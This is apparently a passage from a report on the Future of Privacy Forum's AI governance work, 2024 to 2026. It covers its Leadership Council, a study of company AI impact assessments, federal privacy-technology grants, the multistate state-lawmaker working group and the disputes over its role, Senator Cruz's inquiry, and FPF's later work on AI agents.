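Sixteen of the 18 company members have "privacy" in their job titles, which fits Berrick's finding about who now runs AI governance. Companies hold 60% of the seats, a smaller share than businesses and their lawyers hold on the Advisory Board. Unlike the Advisory Board, the Leadership Council has no members from digital rights groups. It also has none from civil rights, consumer or labour groups. FPF says the council includes civil society, but only the two think tanks come close to that description. The Center can therefore easily consult the companies that build large models, and some regulators, but it has no adviser whose main job is to represent the people those models affect.

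### How companies assess AI risk

In December 2024 the Center published Berrick's report on AI impact assessments, in which an organisation looks for the harms an AI system might cause and decides what to do about them. FPF's staff began in the spring by reading companies' public documents on AI governance. In July they held a workshop with more than 20 member companies, and then dozens of individual meetings. They consulted over 60 companies in all and promised them anonymity.

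Berrick found that companies typically take four steps, though not always in the same order:

1. They start an assessment, because a law requires it or because they see an ethical or business risk. Many repeat it at later stages of a system's life.
2. They gather information about the model and the system around it, such as its training data, its capabilities and its intended and unintended uses.
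3. They weigh the risks against the benefits, often as part of a risk process they already have.
4. They choose measures to reduce the risks and test whether those measures work.

Companies had trouble with most of this. Many could not get the information they wanted from the developers whose models they bought. They also found it hard to foresee every risk or to tell when they had reduced one to an acceptable level.

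Anonymity probably made the companies more open about these problems. But the sample leaned towards FPF's own members, who are likely to take governance more seriously than most firms, and Berrick's main findings refer to "many" or "some" organisations without giving numbers. The report is therefore better evidence of what careful companies find difficult than of how common good practice is.

When information is missing, Berrick mainly advises buyers to ask fewer questions, find someone at the developer who can answer them, or consider another supplier. The summary does not call on developers to disclose more, though FPF had asked developers of hiring tools to do so a year earlier. Several of the largest model developers, which would have to do little under this advice, sit on the Leadership Council, but there is no evidence that they influenced the advice.

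### The two federal awards

In February 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy chose FPF's charity to lead a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). These include differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Banks in different countries could use homomorphic encryption to look for fraud together without showing each other their customers' records.

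Neither NSF nor FPF stated the amounts in its announcement. An NSF grant for a previous research network provided FPF with $300,000 over two years. Government grants were a small part of FPF's income in 2024, so the two awards probably paid for little of its AI work that year.

The awards came directly from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for such a network. NSF wanted it to study the risks of data sharing for "marginalized and vulnerable groups" and to help federal agencies use AI equitably. FPF set up one group of researchers and practitioners and another of regulators. It launched the network on July 9, 2024, with an online workshop and a meeting in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House.

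President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. FPF then removed the order from the title of its announcement and cut references to equity, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman was investigating the awards. NSF's text quotes its official Dilma DaSilva as hoping that people will "benefit equitably" from data sharing. The same quotation in FPF's *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies* lacks the word "equitably". An organisation may update its own description of a project, but it should mark any change to a quotation.

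In June 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum still listed both awards as active and said the network would run through June 2027. The network's page still mentioned marginalised groups and civil rights. Polonetsky had replaced John Verdi as principal investigator. The network had published workshop proceedings and several case studies, including one on differential privacy for end-of-life data.

### Polonetsky on AI and regulation

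Polonetsky was writing about automated decisions well before ChatGPT. *Taming the Golem* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2017) opens with the criticism Facebook faced around the 2016 election. Critics had accused the company of suppressing conservative voices, which it denied, and then blamed it for failing to police false news.

He gave a fuller account of his views in a podcast with Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, in about the spring of 2023. His starting point was consumer protection. As a New York City commissioner he had made the retailer Circuit City refund a 20% restocking fee because customers learned of it only from the receipt. Years later he found out that the shop charged the fee because people were buying big televisions for the Super Bowl and returning them afterwards. He still thought markets often fail to give people the information they need, but he had also learned that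 a bad business practice may be a response to a real problem.

He took a similar view of generative AI, which he called "famously obviously bad as well as incredibly useful". Privacy officers had struggled for years to persuade colleagues that large datasets could be biased, and now anyone could see it by using a chatbot. His view was too hopeful about systems whose output is hidden from the people they affect. A rejected job applicant, for example, never sees how a hiring tool ranked everyone else.

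Polonetsky still placed FPF between the trade groups and the advocates on regulation, as he had in 2008. He was ready for rules on AI but left open whether they should be laws, company policies or industry codes. In Government Technology's *Privacy Nonprofit Unveils Center for Artificial Intelligence*, he was more concerned with how new AI requirements would fit with the privacy assessments governments already had to do.

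He also said he tells staff who advise policymakers, "You're not representing anybody right now". But he hoped their advice would draw on FPF's private discussions with companies, so staff may still see a bill largely as compliance officers do. This mattered more as FPF's audience grew. By late 2024 it included over 200 state lawmakers in an AI working group that FPF convened.

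## The dispute over state AI laws and the work since, 2024 to 2026

FPF became involved in a national dispute over AI regulation through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (MAP-WG). FPF announced the group's expansion in October 2024 and left it four months later, after free-market critics accused it of spreading European-style laws.

### How the working group ran

In an open letter that IAPP published in December 2024, the lawmakers said they began working together in 2022. FPF offered to convene them because Congress had passed no general law on privacy or AI, according to FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states.

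A steering committee chose the topics and speakers. Its chair was James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut who also sits on the Leadership Council of FPF's Center for AI. The other ten members were six Democrats, three Republicans and an official of California's privacy regulator. FPF helped the committee find speakers and organised the meetings, which alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not share details of the discussions, even with other FPF staff. FPF's member companies could take part only when the committee invited one of their experts to speak.

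FPF called itself a "neutral facilitator" and said the working group did not aim to advance specific proposals, though individual lawmakers might release model bills. This distinction was hard to maintain in practice. The open letter's 62 signatories, from 32 states, wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and would release draft models by early January, though no model would carry the whole group's endorsement. FPF's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* then invited the public to comment on two drafts on January 27, 2025: a "High-Risk AI" framework by Maroney and the Colorado senator Robert Rodriguez, and a Texas bill.

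### The bills and what became of them

Ball (2025) pointed out in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that steering committee members had sponsored similar bills in Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas. The bills were meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems. They applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, insurance or schooling.

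Suppose an employer bought an AI tool to screen job applicants. The developer would have to give the employer enough information to assess the tool, and would need its own risk management plan. The employer would also need a risk management plan, along with an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. If the tool discriminated, either the developer or the employer could be liable for negligence.

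The law's reach depended on the meaning of "substantial factor". An employer who uses ChatGPT to filter CVs still makes the final choice, but only among the candidates that ChatGPT lets through. Free-market groups feared that a broad definition could cover a great deal of ordinary software. Consumer groups feared that a narrow one would let companies escape the law by having someone approve whatever the AI recommended, a fault that critics had found in New York City's hiring law.

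| State | Sponsor on the steering committee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Robert Rodriguez (D) | SB 205 became law in May 2024; legislators later moved its start date from February to June 30, 2026 |
| Virginia | Michelle Maldonado (D) | HB 2094 narrowly passed; Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025 |
| Texas | Giovanni Capriglione (R) | Capriglione replaced his bill in March 2025 with the narrower HB 149, which passed with a start date of January 1, 2026 |
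| Connecticut | James Maroney (D) | SB 2 failed in 2024 under a veto threat; the Senate passed a reduced version in 2025, but it did not become law |

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 205 while complaining of its "complex compliance regime". A state task force then spent months looking for improvements and ended in January 2025 without agreeing on what "substantial factor" should mean. By October 2025 no other state had passed a comparable law, according to FPF's survey *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025). *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reported significant developments in Colorado in the first half of 2026.

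The Texas law uses many of the same terms as Colorado's but requires far less of companies. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that the law also creates a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI with some legal protection. Connecticut settled for amending its data privacy law to cover some automated decisions.

### The free-market critics

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center, made the most detailed case against FPF. In January 2025 he wrote only that the bills seemed to have emerged from its working group. On February 13, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act Is Coming to America* that FPF's role was, "in many ways", to help export European technology regulation to American legislatures. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, often in identical language,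 that FPF staff had published broadly supportive op-eds, and that legislators had publicly thanked them. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had led the effort, but he found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral.

His comparison of the texts is good evidence that the Virginia bill's drafters borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Both exempt a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", and their other exemptions also match closely. But any lawmaker can copy the act, which is public, so we can infer little about FPF from the borrowing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also compared the bill with the act in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next for State-Level AI* and judged that the differences far outweighed the similarities.

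Ball also objected to the bills on grounds unrelated to their origin. He thought an impact assessment made some sense for a bank's lending model, which has one or two uses, but not for ChatGPT, which may have thousands in a single business. He cited an estimate that complying with the EU act would typically add 5% to 15% to what companies spend on AI. That estimate predates ChatGPT, and he suspected the true cost would be higher.

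On January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a neutral facilitator. This account comes from *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, a news story excerpted on R Street's website, so one side of the exchange chose the text. In a March article for R Street, Thierer blamed the MAP-WG for "copycat bills" in about a dozen states but did not name FPF.

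Others made stronger claims with less evidence. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, wrote in Fox News (2025) that nonprofits like FPF were "busy drafting state bills", but he cited no draft that FPF had written. He said the federal government had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years. An earlier opinion piece in UnHerd listed $1.7 million from three agencies and acknowledged that Polonetsky denied drafting or supporting the Texas bill.

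### Consumer groups and Workday

Consumer groups thought the bills were too weak. At the January 27 sessions, the Consumer Federation of America warned lawmakers about overbroad exemptions and legal defences (*CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, 2025). It wanted people to be able to sue companies that broke the law. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the group for the same right that week (EPIC, 2025). Both organisations criticised the drafts but did not criticise FPF. They were able to do so at sessions FPF had advertised, which supports FPF's claim to bring in different views.

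The exemption for human review worried consumer groups most. According to the news story on R Street's site, the bills waived their requirements when there was "sufficient human review", and the groups expected companies to have one employee rubber-stamp the AI's output.

R Street has its own reasons to stress that consumer groups also disliked the bills, but earlier reporting supports the account. In early 2024 a reporter obtained a confidential model bill that Workday had circulated among lawmakers. It covered only tools built or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Critics pointed out that an employer could deny that its tool was the controlling factor, and that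 the bill required no independent audit to check. Workday replied that the law should treat a decision differently when an informed person remains in control of it.

Bills in six states closely resembled Workday's draft. One was by Maroney, who said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the text. The advocates The Record interviewed blamed Workday and did not mention FPF. The Communications Workers of America, a labour union, did the same in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), which warns members about "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states.

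A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's multistate group on March 1, 2024. Workday had written hiring guidance with FPF the year before and has a seat on the Leadership Council. But it lobbied legislators directly and sent Maroney its bill, so it did not need FPF to reach him.

Support from Workday, a large company, also suggests that the bills were more than a left-wing project. But Workday withdrew its endorsement of a similar California bill after legislators amended it, according to Pluribus News. Other businesses opposed the bills from the start, and the technology trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the Virginia bill.

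### Polonetsky's answer

Polonetsky responded on February 25, 2025, in a statement that Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its announcement of the group.

He wrote that FPF "did not play any role" in the Texas bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, and had held local hearings. None of the critics produced a document showing that FPF drafted the bill. But the denial of "any role" was too strong, because Capriglione sat on the steering committee and FPF had invited comments on his bill a month earlier. Capriglione had already introduced the bill by then, so the comment session does not show that FPF helped create it.

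Polonetsky also wrote that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for its work with the group or on other state legislation. His critics had shown that FPF received federal money, but not that any of it paid for state work. Grants can support such work indirectly, by covering salaries and overheads that FPF would otherwise pay itself, but that is a much less serious accusation than the one his critics made.

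He denied that FPF worked to import European rules and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. He said the group gave lawmakers a way to find common ground and avoid a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. This plausibly explains the shared wording, since lawmakers who want consistent laws will write similar bills. It also means FPF helped bring about some of the similarity its critics objected to.

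His description of FPF as a neutral facilitator was only partly accurate, because FPF was advising on some of the bills while it convened their sponsors. FPF did not control the agenda, and it said it typically does not endorse bills. But it wrote in a 2024 report on state AI legislation that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Tatiana Rice, who ran the working group for FPF, had also sent Connecticut legislators comments on Maroney's bill in February 2024.

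Polonetsky eventually withdrew FPF from the group so that "misperceptions" about the group would not harm FPF's wider mission. Maroney thought this was a shame. In Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025), he said FPF had been "purely providing administrative support" and that the group was "on pause" until a new convener took over. Maroney chaired the group and advised FPF, so he was not a neutral source.

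The group survived, although FIRE, a free-speech organisation that opposed the bills, wrote in *AI is new — the laws that govern it don't have to be* that it "broke down" in February. In May its members were preparing a letter against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Capriglione was among those planning to meet again in July. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy became the new convener, according to the training company AI CERTs, whose site is a weak source.

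### The Cruz inquiry

On April 7, 2025, six weeks after FPF withdrew, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky to ask how much the two federal awards for privacy-enhancing technologies had influenced FPF's work in the states. He cited no payment that connected the awards to that work.

He had better evidence that FPF had retitled and edited its press release on the awards, because he could cite an archived copy of the original. UnHerd had reported similar deletions from FPF's website in January. Trump had told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, so FPF may have been trying to protect its awards. Polonetsky's February statement did not mention the edits.

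Cruz's claims about the state bills were the weakest part of his case. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he called FPF "a key player in the creation" of the Texas bill, but his letter to Polonetsky contains no evidence that FPF drafted it. In a footnote, the committee listed measures from Virginia, Texas and Colorado as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", but only Colorado's was a law. Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's two weeks earlier, and Capriglione had already replaced the Texas bill. The FPF documents he cited on state bills were Rice's comments on the Connecticut bill and an article about Colorado's law.

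By June Cruz was also leading the Senate push for a moratorium on state AI laws, which divided his party, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The Senate dropped the moratorium on July 1, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). In December Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI rules.

Cruz gave FPF until April 21 to answer. Among other things, he asked for the names of its registered lobbyists, a list of its AI meetings since January 2024, and every existing web page it had changed since the day of the 2024 election. FPF does not appear to have published a reply, and the committee does not appear to have published any findings. FPF still listed both awards as active in June 2026, so it does not seem to have lost the money because of the inquiry.

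### FPF's AI work since

FPF kept studying state AI laws after it stopped convening the people who write them. For their October 2025 survey, Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how companies develop or use AI. Other trackers counted over 1,000 AI bills that year. FPF's count was lower because it left out bills that updated criminal law, dealt with subjects such as elections and housing, or merely mentioned AI.

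The paper counted 20 of the 210 bills, around 9%, as enacted. That count included any bill both chambers had passed, and nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision. It excluded bills solely about government use of AI, although these made up about 30% of the 210. Of the bills that directly regulated industry, roughly 14% passed.

Legislators had moved away from broad laws like Colorado's towards narrower ones, many of which require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Five of the 20 measures concerned chatbots. Democrats introduced more than three-quarters of all the bills, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those signed into law. The authors also found that Colorado's definitions had influenced narrower laws in Republican-led Utah and Montana. They described the argument over "EU-style" regulation without mentioning that FPF had been at the centre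 of it.

In 2026 FPF turned to AI agents. The 2025 survey had warned that risk assessments might not suit them, because an agent makes many decisions in sequence and it is hard to trace which one caused a harm. In the summer of 2026, lawmakers in Congress and in California each proposed one of the first bills on agents. FPF staff pointed out that the bills defined an agent quite differently and argued for shared terms. On October 19 the Center for AI began a series of four online roundtables on agents and privacy. The second, planned for December 15, will cover what happens when agents share data, memories and inferences with each other.

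FPF also argued that developers have no standard way to measure privacy risks, although they use standard tests to compare what their models can do. Privacy benchmarks could be more useful than the impact assessments in the state bills, which companies write themselves, because anyone with access to a model could run the same test on it.

Polonetsky's statements on AI in 2025 were mostly about the states. In January, he noted in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (Polonetsky, 2025) that state lawmakers had introduced more than 700 AI bills the year before. He expected Congress to prioritize online speech and child safety over AI. In his February statement he put more weight on competition, writing that American leadership required US companies to succeed and win against China. He still wanted "pragmatic protections", so his emphasis changed more than his position, and the change suited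 the new administration. In 2026 his staff presented much of FPF's AI work. Rice, for example, briefed privacy lawyers on new bills with Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*.

On state AI legislation, FPF now mainly analyses and explains bills. It still brings together companies, researchers and regulators to discuss AI, and it still lists Maroney as a member of its Leadership Council.
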